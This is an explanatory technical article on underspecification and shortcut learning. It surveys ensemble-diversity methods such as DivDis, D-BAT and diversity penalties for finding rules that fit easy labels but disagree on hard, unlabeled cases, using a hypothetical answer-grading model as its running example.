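# Training ensembles of diverse hypotheses to expose disagreement on hard cases

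## What do labels on easy cases leave undecided?

Supervised learning fits a function to labeled examples in the hope that it will also give right answers on unlabeled ones. Often the labels don't narrow the choice of function enough for this to work. Several functions can match every label and still give different answers on new cases, and an ordinary training run returns one of them with no sign that there were others. Methods such as DivDis and D-BAT (both from 2022) and ACE (2025) instead train several functions to match all the labels and reward them for disagreeing elsewhere. The cases where they disagree should then be the ones that the labels did not settle.

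The *source data* are the labeled training cases, here usually easy ones. The *target data* are the unlabeled and usually harder cases on which someone wants answers. A *hypothesis* is one trained function from inputs to answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced DivDis, gives the example of photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background both label these photographs perfectly. A single labeled picture of a cow in a desert would separate the two, but the source data contain none. The paper also cites chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

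The *intended rule* is the rule the trainer wants the model to follow on all cases. A *shortcut* is another rule that matches the source labels but departs from the intended rule on target data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. One could sort the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, and all three rules would give the same answers on new pictures of the same kind. A small fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects' positions changed. People would have sorted by shape because of a preference they already had, which the training pictures don't supply.

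Suppose developers train a grader, a model that reads a question with a proposed answer and outputs a verdict of right or wrong. They want it to judge correctness, but they train it on easy questions, where the rules "the answer is correct" and "a typical reader would accept it" always give the same verdict. They also have 100 hard questions without labels. The two rules agree on 80 of these. Ten of the others have correct answers that a typical reader would reject, and ten have wrong answers that a typical reader would accept. A grader that has perfectly learned reader acceptance will score 100% on any easy questions the developers hold back for testing and 80% on the hard ones, but the developers can't see the second score because they have no labels for the hard questions.

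The *mix rate*, a term from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), is the share of target cases on which the candidate rules disagree. For the grader it is 20/100 = 0.2, with 0.1 in each direction. With three or more rules, a case counts if any two of them differ. If a model follows the shortcut perfectly, its accuracy on target cases is one minus the mix rate between the shortcut and the intended rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity the "spurious ratio", which is 0.8 for the grader. The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper instead measures how far the source data depart from a perfect match between the rules.

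### Why more easy labels do not help

The grader has a problem of *complete correlation*, where the shortcut and the intended rule agree on every source case. Most work on shortcuts has dealt with a milder problem, in which a few source cases break the pattern. For example, Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of water or land, has 4,795 training images, and 240 of them show a bird against the unusual background. A training method can give those 240 images extra weight. Lee and colleagues deleted them to create a completely correlated version, so such a method has nothing to reweight.

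A larger source dataset makes accidental matches between a feature and the label less likely, but it does not remove a complete correlation that has a systematic cause. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates the probability that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature lines up with the label by chance on all *n* positive examples. It is 2^(1−*n*), which is 1 for one example and about one in 500 for ten. But if the correct answers to easy questions are also the ones that look right, then labels on easy questions fit both "choose the correct answer" and "choose the answer that looks right", however many questions are added. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related formal result for learners that train on several environments, meaning batches of data collected under different conditions. If the environments do not differ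 detectably in how the shortcut relates to the label, the intended structure can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few environments that differ a good deal can be more useful than many similar ones.

### The set of functions that fit

A task is *underspecified* when several rules fit its source data equally well. The standard analogy is a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions, and the solving procedure determines which one is found. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied the term to whole training pipelines and looked for underspecification in production-grade pipelines for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, and got models that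 had the same held-out performance but behaved differently under stress tests.

Lee and colleagues define the collection of candidates exactly. Let *F* be the class of functions available to the learner and *L*(*f*) the risk of a function *f*, which is its expected loss on the source distribution. For a small number ε ≥ 0, the near-optimal set is

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

The usual way to choose between models is to compare their scores on held-out labeled source data. That cannot work within this set, because every member has low expected loss on such data by definition. If the risk is the error rate, two members can disagree on at most a share 2ε of source cases, since at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. At ε = 0.01, that is 2% of source cases. This limit does not apply to target data. When the shortcut is completely correlated with the label in the source data, even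 ε = 0 does not rule it out, because it makes no errors there.

The set is usually infinite, and comparing functions across all conceivable inputs is hopeless. Lee and colleagues therefore bring in a finite unlabeled dataset *D* from the target distribution and treat two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every case in it:

f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for all x ∈ D.

Comparing hypotheses only on *D* reduces each one to a finite list of answers. Two hypotheses that give the same answers throughout *D* count as the same, so the search looks only for differences that appear there. The grader's 100 hard questions, with two possible verdicts each, allow at most 2^100 lists of verdicts, however large the network is.

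Fixing the 80 shared verdicts still leaves 2^20, or about a million, possible patterns of verdicts on the other 20 questions. Correctness is one of these patterns and reader acceptance is another. Nearly all the rest match correctness on some questions and reader acceptance on others, and a flexible enough network could produce many of them while still fitting every easy label. The definition does not distinguish the rules a person would name from the rest.

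The intended rule must also be among those that best fit the labels. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the training data favor the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink may have reflected information that was not otherwise in the image, so a predictor had to use it to score best. The grader would have the same problem if typical readers had written its answer key. Wherever those readers erred on an easy question, "a typical reader would accept it" would fit the labels better than "the answer is correct", and a search among the best-fitting rules would move away from the rule the developers want.

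### Which rule training returns

When several rules fit the labels, networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, tend to learn the simplest one. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. To isolate it, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, with 50,000 training images. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a color photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. Either half is enough to predict the label, and GoogLeNet, one of the networks they tested, reached 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks alone. But when the images contained both halves, GoogLeNet and three other networks relied only on the digit. Randomizing the photograph left their outputs essentially unchanged, while randomizing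 the digit scrambled them.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a test of underspecification by adding unlabeled target images in which digits and vehicles are paired independently, so zeros with trucks and ones with cars appear for the first time. The vehicle is the intended feature and the mix rate is 0.5, so a model that uses only the digit scores 50%. In their experiment, ordinary training did no better than 50%, and neither did Group DRO or JTT, two methods designed to make models robust to shortcuts.

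The bias toward simple features can persist even when more complex features fit the labels better. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on synthetic data where the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and more complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks used the simple feature and reached only about 95% test accuracy.

Small networks on artificial images are thin evidence, but there is now also a proof for an even smaller setting. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network whose intended rule is "exclusive or". The label depends on whether two bits of the input differ, so neither bit alone predicts it. A third bit equals the label in all but a share λ of the training cases. If λ shrinks fast enough as the input gets longer, the network learns the third bit first,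 exponentially fast, and reliance on it then suppresses the intended rule. Accuracy tends to 1 on cases where the third bit matches the label and to 0 where it doesn't. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn the intended rule if the third bit carried no information. For a fixed λ, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule, though it does not forget the shortcut.

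*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. It treats learning as data compression, in which a learner switches from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the better fit saves more description length than the more complex rule adds. This would imply that the learner never switches under complete correlation, because the shortcut already fits every source label.

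"Simplest" can mean several things, because the literature uses notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. The bias also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that in simplified linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns components of the solution one at a time, whereas spectral gradient descent, a theoretical stand-in for the newer optimizer Muon, learns them all at the same speed and loses this form of the bias. Architecture also matters, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, by design, could not have used position to sort the stars and moons. The MNIST-CIFAR result can change with the training method. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method, based on what it calls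 spectral dynamics, that yields networks that do use the photograph. Benoit and colleagues more cautiously describe training as converging to the fitting hypothesis most aligned with the learner's *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some fitting rules over others. It is not obvious which of the two rules that would be for the grader.

The developers also can't find out by checking how confident the grader is. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that once a model has learned a shortcut, its uncertainty estimates depend on the shortcut too, so the model is highly confident on some points it gets wrong. Shah and colleagues also describe how a network that uses only the simple feature stays confident even when several complex features contradict it. A grader that has learned to predict whether readers accept an answer will be most confident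 about the most persuasive wrong answers.

### Three ways to get a hard case wrong

Underspecification is only one cause of mistakes on hard questions. The grader may approve a persuasive falsehood because the easy labels were compatible with doing so. It may instead have learned the intended rule but be unable to apply it to, say, a forty-step proof. Or the item itself may be noisy, with ambiguous wording, a missing figure, or a wrong recorded answer, in which case even a perfect grader would appear to be mistaken.

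Disagreement among rules that fit the labels helps only with mistakes that come from what the labels leave undecided. It does not measure how hard a question is. A long, very hard calculation can still be among the 80 questions on which correctness and reader acceptance coincide, while a short trick question may be among the 20 on which they differ.

Hypotheses that lack ability can hide errors or create misleading disagreements. Suppose the developers manage to train one hypothesis for each rule, and both misjudge the same six of the 80 shared questions. The two hypotheses still disagree on exactly 20 questions, so their disagreements don't reveal the six errors. If the hypotheses fail on different questions instead, they produce disagreements unrelated to the choice between rules. Daniels and colleagues raise this second possibility about one of their own experiments, where the target cases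 are uniformly harder than the source cases. The shift in difficulty might lead hypotheses to disagree consistently even on cases where the underlying concepts agree.

Label noise causes harm later, when someone collects a label to choose between the hypotheses. If the label is for one of the 20 questions and is wrong, it counts as evidence for the wrong rule.

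## Can an ensemble find the alternatives without seeing hard cases?

The simplest way to look for other rules that fit the labels is to train the same network several times. An *ordinary ensemble* is a set of models with the same architecture, training method and dataset but different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers often treat disagreement among members as a sign that an answer is uncertain. If some seeds led to the intended rule and others to a shortcut, the members would disagree on cases where the labels don't determine the answer, and developers wouldn't need to collect hard cases in advance.

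Changing the random seed does not remove a network's preference for simple features, so every run can learn the same shortcut. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built images from four tiles, each of which predicted the label. They trained 32 networks from different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network relied on the tile with a handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only the other tiles were informative. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with 100 networks on each of three datasets. In a dataset of colored shapes, where color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label, all 100 networks relied on color. In one dataset of faces, all 100 relied on ethnicity rather than age or gender, and in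 another, all 100 relied on pale skin rather than an oval face.

If the developers trained 100 graders this way and all of them learned reader acceptance, the graders would agree on every hard question, including the 20 they got wrong.

### Seeds that do diverge

Seeds do sometimes lead to different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, on the MNLI dataset. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI examples, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

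McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", even though both sentences use the same words. Accuracy on such swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%. On pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "the tourist by the manager saw the artists", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss in the space of possible weights.

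However, even 100 copies missed some alternatives. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor", nearly every copy classified it as implying that the student stopped the doctor. The best copy got 4% of these pairs right, and the average was 1%. An ensemble of all 100 would have shown almost no disagreement on these pairs.

D'Amour and colleagues ran similar tests on image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies' accuracy on the usual test images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions, pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 51% of images. They disagreed on 25% of ordinary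 test images from the same classes. For copies of a larger model trained on far more data, disagreement was 25% on ObjectNet and 9% on the ordinary images.

Much of the disagreement on ObjectNet probably comes from scattered errors rather than from the models having learned different rules. The ResNet-50 copies got only 26% of its images right, and their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Models that get most images wrong can easily get them wrong in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether scattered errors alone could explain the differences in accuracy and found that they probably could not (p = 0.002), so some copies seem to be systematically better than others. But the rate of disagreement doesn't separate these systematic differences from the scattered errors.

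Their medical example is easier to interpret. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random initialization at the fine-tuning stage. Two of these models had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. D'Amour and colleagues call such reruns a "conservative indicator" of underspecification. If the runs disagree, the training process did not determine which rule the model learns, but if they agree, another rule that none of them found may still fit the labels.

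It is not fully clear why seeds diverge on HANS but not on the four-tile images. One difference is that the digit tile fits every training label, while word overlap is an imperfect guide in MNLI. That can't be the whole explanation, because architecture also matters. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained 100 copies each of six network types on artificial data consistent with two generalizations. Some types learned the same generalization in every run, while others varied between runs.

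Changing the optimizer may diversify an ensemble more than changing the seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with three optimizers to forecast how much stock prices would fluctuate. With the starting weights and data order held fixed, switching optimizers changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer in eleven of twelve comparisons. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. This is a noisy forecasting task with no known shortcut, so we can't infer whether a mix of optimizers would have found the other three tiles.

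### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement in an ordinary ensemble reflects the training procedure rather than what the data leave open. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge rather than from noise. In Young's main example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training inputs come from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. In another region, the label equals the bit, so a single observation there reveals it, but no amount of data from the training region helps to predict it. The grader's developers are in a similar position with their easy and hard questions.

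Young proves two results about ensembles, for different kinds of training. One is that disagreement can vanish while the uncertainty remains. The proof assumes that a single prediction has the lowest expected loss given the data, and that the model class contains it. It also assumes that training approaches this prediction from almost any seed as resources grow, and that the measure of disagreement is bounded, continuous and zero when all members are identical. Under these assumptions, every member learns the same hedged answer, which is 50–50 in the example. Young confirmed this with ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout, while the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

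This result doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier trained on easy cases. The expected loss in the proof includes the uncertain query, because Young considers models trained across many problems, each with its own hidden bit. Such a model is trained on problems with both values of the bit, so it learns to hedge. The grader's loss covers only easy questions, so many functions share the lowest loss and the uniqueness assumption fails. The result could matter for a language model that learns the grading task from examples in its prompt, since Young includes in-context predictors among the models covered.

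The other result concerns models that fit their training data exactly and have weights to spare. Young analyzes a linear model with more weights than training examples, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights with standard deviation α. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input *x* is

α² ‖P x‖²,

where *P x* is the part of *x* that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so they keep their random starting values. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ² ‖P x‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a setting that the developer chose for other reasons. In Young's experiments with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

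Still, both formulas contain the same ‖P x‖². If input A has four times the correct variance of input B, it also has four times the ensemble variance, whatever α is. An ensemble of this kind would therefore rank cases for review in the right order. This assumes that the true weights vary equally in every direction, and it applies to the variance of a numerical score; disagreement about the final verdict is less robust.

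Suppose a linear model has a shortcut feature with values of ±3 and an intended feature with values of ±1, and the verdict is the sign of its output. The only training input is (3, 1), with label +1. On a new input (3, −1), the shortcut gives +1 and the intended rule gives −1. By Young's formula, the ensemble's outputs on this input have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.9α. If α = 1, about a third of the members give the intended verdict. If α = 0.1, only about one in 80,000 does. The variance is still above zero on this input but exactly zero on (3, 1), so comparing the members' numerical scores could reveal the conflict even when their verdicts are unanimous.

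D'Amour and colleagues found the same dependence on starting values in a simulated epidemic. Early case counts show how fast infections grow but not how long each person stays infectious. Models that fitted the early counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. How widely the predictions varied depended on the distribution from which the researchers drew the starting value for the infectious period.

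### Pushing models toward different features

Instead of hoping that seeds will diverge, Teney and colleagues penalize models for relying on the same features. They train many classifiers together, usually small ones on top of a shared network. The penalty uses each classifier's *input gradient*, which measures how its top score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If two classifiers have similar gradients, they are probably using the same features. The training objective is

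Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ).

Here R(gᵢ) is the ordinary training loss of classifier *i*, hₖ is training example *k* as the classifier receives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large when two gradients point in the same direction.

The method needs no target data because gradients at the training points affect predictions elsewhere. Near a training point h₀, a classifier's output is approximately

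gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇gᵢ(h₀).

The labels give every classifier the same first term, but the penalty makes the second term differ between classifiers. Their predictions therefore differ more on inputs farther from the training data.

Teney and colleagues tested this on the four-tile images, which combine a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a color photograph. To see which tile a model used, they made four test sets, each with one informative tile and three random ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. The top row shows how much this small network could learn from each tile when it was trained with only that tile informative.

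| Models trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informative tile in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 seeds, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models, with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models, with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

The penalty finds rules that ordinary ensembles miss. Dropout and three other standard regularizers never exceeded 55% accuracy on the three neglected tiles. But the search still favors easy features. More of the models used the digit and clothing tiles than the other two, and even the best of 96 models was 7 points less accurate on the photograph than the network could be. These figures also depend on using labeled test data to choose the best model. Someone without those labels would be left with all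 96 classifiers, and the weak ones' errors would add to the disagreements.

The gains on natural photographs were much smaller. One dataset shows people doing six activities, with different backgrounds in the training and test images. The best of 64 models reached 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it, and two simpler regularizers reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests whether a classifier trained on three visual styles can handle a fourth, the best model improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. To check that they hadn't merely picked a lucky model, Teney and colleagues tested the best PACS model on a different dataset. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is guessing), rose from 74.6% to 79.7%.

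Training a diverse ensemble does not guarantee that any of its models will learn the intended rule. If there are too few models, one may mix the intended feature with a shortcut, and if there are too many, the intended rule may be split among them so that no model follows all of it.

For tabular data, a more direct way to obtain models that use different features is to withhold some columns from each model. In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso (2025) train models on random subsets of columns and keep those that perform about equally well. They group the models by which columns drive their predictions, then select a set with contrasting explanations. They treat disagreement within the set as a warning that new data differ from the training data. They report AUROC gains of up to about 0.2 on problems where a large share of the candidate models perform well. Withholding columns helps only if the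 shortcut occupies columns of its own, so it would not help in the grader's case, where the same words make an answer both correct and persuasive.

### Generating the missing cases

Scimeca and colleagues try to generate the cases missing from the source data. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the same images as the classifiers, in which the features are completely correlated. If the generator is trained long enough to produce realistic images but not long enough to closely reproduce its training data, some of its images combine features in new ways. For example, a generator trained on images where each shape appeared in only one color produced shapes in other colors. They then train 100 classifiers to fit the real labels and to disagree on about 3,000 generated images.

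They tried five ways of rewarding disagreement, including one adapted from DivDis, and counted how many classifiers stopped relying mainly on the shortcut. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with real images that contained the missing combinations. The table gives the best result for each dataset.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Moved off it, generated images | Moved off it, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
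| ColorDSprites | Color | 11% | 16% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

Scimeca and colleagues describe generated and real images as largely comparable. Generated images did lead some models in the ordinary ensemble to abandon the shortcut, but noticeably fewer than real images did, and most models kept the shortcut in either case. With the DivDis objective, generated images led 6%, 2% and 0% of the models to abandon it.

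The diversified models also fitted the source data less well. On UTKFace, the objective that moved 23% of the models lowered average validation accuracy from 92% to 82%. On CelebA, the objective that moved 9% lowered it from 86% to 65%. A model that gets a third of the source cases wrong hasn't really learned an alternative rule that fits the labels, and its disagreements are hard to interpret.

The approach also depends on the generator producing the right kind of new case. Recombining colors and shapes is fairly easy, but a generator trained on easy questions would have to invent questions whose wrong answers persuade typical readers. The easy questions contain no examples of these.

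### When rewarding diversity hurts

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied how diversity affects the performance of nearly 600 ensembles of neural network classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Training methods that traded some of each network's accuracy for more diverse predictions helped ensembles of small networks but hurt ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often did not hurt the ensembles of large networks.

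A large network may already get nearly all the labeled cases right, and two models that are both right about a case cannot disagree on it. The models can then only earn a reward for disagreement by making mistakes or becoming less confident. Small networks make more errors, and if diversity makes them err on different cases, a vote can correct some of those errors.

This finding applies when the goal is an accurate combined prediction and the reward for disagreement covers cases the models can already answer correctly. It is a weaker objection to rewarding disagreement only on cases the labels leave open, where a model can change its answer without contradicting any label. It is also less relevant if the developers want to find a better rule among the members instead of averaging them. Teney and colleagues, for instance, train a collection of models to select one from it. But the problem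 returns if the reward also covers hard cases on which all the plausible rules agree, because the models can then disagree only if at least one model is wrong.

### Perturbing a finished model

Perturb-and-Correct, a method from Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, avoids most of the loss in accuracy by starting from a model that already works. It makes each ensemble member in three steps:

1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer. This alters the signals *h*(*x*) that the layer passes on, turning them into *h̃*(*x*).
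2. Run a set *S* of source examples through the altered layer.
3. Refit the next layer so that it cancels the effect of the changes on those examples.

If the next layer originally had weights W₀ and offsets b₀, the third step chooses new values W and b that minimize

Σ_{x∈S} ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖² + λ‖b − b₀‖².

The first term makes the repaired layer reproduce the original network's internal signals, and the other two keep the repair small. The procedure needs no labels, because the original network supplies the values to match.

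The repair works on a new input if the random changes' effects on the source examples predict their effect on that input. Quint derives an exact expression for the remainder when this fails. A weighted sum of the changes in the layer's signals at the source examples is subtracted from the change at the new input, and the difference is then passed through the original next layer. Ensemble members disagree because different random changes leave different remainders.

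Quint mostly tested whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the method separated familiar images from those of two similar datasets with an AUROC of 91.6%, and from those of four more distant datasets with 95.1%. An ordinary ensemble of five networks scored 91.1% and 94.6%, though it classified familiar images more accurately (96.6% against 95.6%). The original network took 8,010 seconds to train and the new method added at most about 100, whereas training 50 separate networks would have taken about 400,500. Running 50 members on new inputs takes about as long with either method.

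With a large image model trained on ImageNet, adding the repair step to the same random changes raised the score on similar datasets from 72.5% to 76.5%. A simpler method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, did better still, at 78.8%. In nine of 11 simulated robot-control tasks, Perturb-and-Correct detected data from random actions better than five other ensemble and approximation methods. In a separate set of runs on a simulated humanoid, however, its AUROC was 0.34, so it was usually more uncertain about the familiar data than about the unfamiliar data.

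These experiments test novelty detection, and a case can be disputed without being novel. In the image experiments, the score is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities, which also rises when all members are equally unsure. More importantly, every member is made from the same finished model. If that model is a grader that judges answers by whether readers accept them, the repair makes each member reproduce the grader's internal signals on easy questions, and nothing in the random changes favors judging by correctness over any other departure from those signals. Quint also notes that a shift in the data need not increase disagreement. A persuasive wrong answer to a hard question may affect the grader's hidden layers much as a persuasive right answer to an easy one does, in which case the repair would keep the members in agreement.

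## How do DivDis and D-BAT make hypotheses disagree on unlabeled cases?

Methods that train only on easy cases have no direct way to make hypotheses differ on hard ones. The grader's developers also have 100 unlabeled hard questions, and DivDis and D-BAT can use such cases. DivDis, from Lee and colleagues, trains several output layers on one network and rewards two hypotheses for giving statistically independent answers on the unlabeled cases. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains separate networks one after another and rewards the second for contradicting the first on those cases.

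### Independent heads on one network

DivDis uses a network with several *heads*, which are output layers that share all the earlier layers. Each head produces its own answer, so a network with *N* heads supplies *N* hypotheses for little more than the price of one. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labeled source cases and a batch of unlabeled target cases, and run both through the network.
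2. On the source batch, compute each head's cross-entropy. This is the usual classification loss, and it is low when the head gives the correct label a high probability.
3. On the target batch, compute the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads.
4. On the same target batch, measure how far each head's overall mix of answers departs from an expected mix.
5. Adjust the weights of the whole network to reduce the weighted sum of these losses.

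The sum is

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head *i*, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two target terms. The extra batch roughly doubles the time and memory that a training step needs.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's. For two heads it is

L_MI = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is the share of target cases on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. Because heads output probabilities, the code estimates p(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities on each case and averaging the products over the batch.

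Suppose two fully confident heads each approve half of the hard answers. If their verdicts are independent, each of the four possible combinations covers a quarter of the cases. Every fraction inside the logarithm is then (1/4)/(1/4) = 1, so the mutual information is 0. If the heads always agree, only two combinations occur, each on half of the cases, and the sum is 2 × ½ × ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the heads always disagree, there are also only two combinations, and the sum is the same. This is the highest possible value for two yes-or-no answers, so DivDis penalizes heads that always disagree as heavily as heads that always agree.

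Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two heads can contradict each other everywhere while relying on the same feature. For example, a head that approves exactly the hard answers a typical reader would reject still relies on reader acceptance. Making the heads independent rules this out, but it can also require more disagreement than the task contains. If half of the 100 proposed answers are correct, and correctness and reader acceptance agree on 80 of them, their mutual information is 0.19. DivDis would favor a pair of rules that agreed on only 50. How well the method works therefore depends on the mix rate.

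A head could also bring its mutual information with every other head to zero by giving the same answer to all target cases, since a constant answer carries no information. The third term in the sum prevents this:

L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ).

Here p(ŷᵢ) is the head's mix of answers on the target data, p(y) is the expected mix, and D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If the expected mix is 50–50, a head that always gives the same answer incurs a penalty of ln 2. The developer has to supply p(y), usually by using the label frequencies in the source data. This estimate doesn't seem to need much precision. On the Waterbirds images, accuracy on the worst group stayed near 80% even when the expected share was set as low as 0.1.

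### Which lines the heads find

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a square. The labeled points fill only two quadrants, with class 0 in the upper left and class 1 in the lower right. The unlabeled target points fill all four. Horizontal, vertical, and upward-sloping lines through the center all separate the labeled classes. The vertical line is the intended rule.

When the model had two heads, both learned similar boundaries for about the first 100 steps, and their mutual information rose while the cross-entropy fell. Then the mutual information fell too, and the heads separated until one relied on horizontal position and the other on vertical position. One head was much more accurate on the target points than an ordinarily trained network. On their project page, Lee and colleagues compare the penalty to a repulsive force between functions.

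Two lines that fit the labels can disagree only in the upper right and lower left quadrants, which together hold half of the target points. To be independent, the lines must disagree on exactly half of the target points, which means every point in those quadrants. Only the horizontal and vertical lines do this, so the heads end up at those two lines.

Lee and colleagues then trained 20 heads, each restricted to a straight line. Twenty heads form 190 pairs, most of which cannot be independent. The lines instead spread across the whole range that fits the labels, including the diagonal. They covered this range well, but a range of angles is much easier to cover than the million or so patterns of verdicts the grader could give.

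DivDis still found both lines when noise made the vertical one fit the labels imperfectly, and so harder to learn than the horizontal one. In a version of the task with three input dimensions, independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, whereas each DivDis head relied more heavily on particular dimensions.

### D-BAT's worst-case argument

D-BAT grew out of an attempt to bound how wrong an ordinary model could be on the target data. Call this model h₁. Let L_T(h, h′) be the expected loss of *h* on target data when *h′* supplies the labels, and let *H\** be the set of hypotheses that fit the source labels best. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some hypothesis *h\** is optimal on both the source and the target data. If *h\** gives the true target labels, then the true loss of h₁ is L_T(h₁, *h\**). Nobody knows which hypothesis *h\** is, but it belongs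 to *H\**, so

L_T(h₁, h\*) ≤ max_{h₂ ∈ H\*} L_T(h₁, h₂).

In words, h₁'s error on the target data is at most its largest disagreement there with any hypothesis that fits the source labels. This bound does not depend on target labels. Earlier theory on adapting models to new data used a similar quantity, called discrepancy, but took the maximum over all hypotheses. Restricting the maximum to hypotheses that fit the source labels gives a tighter bound.

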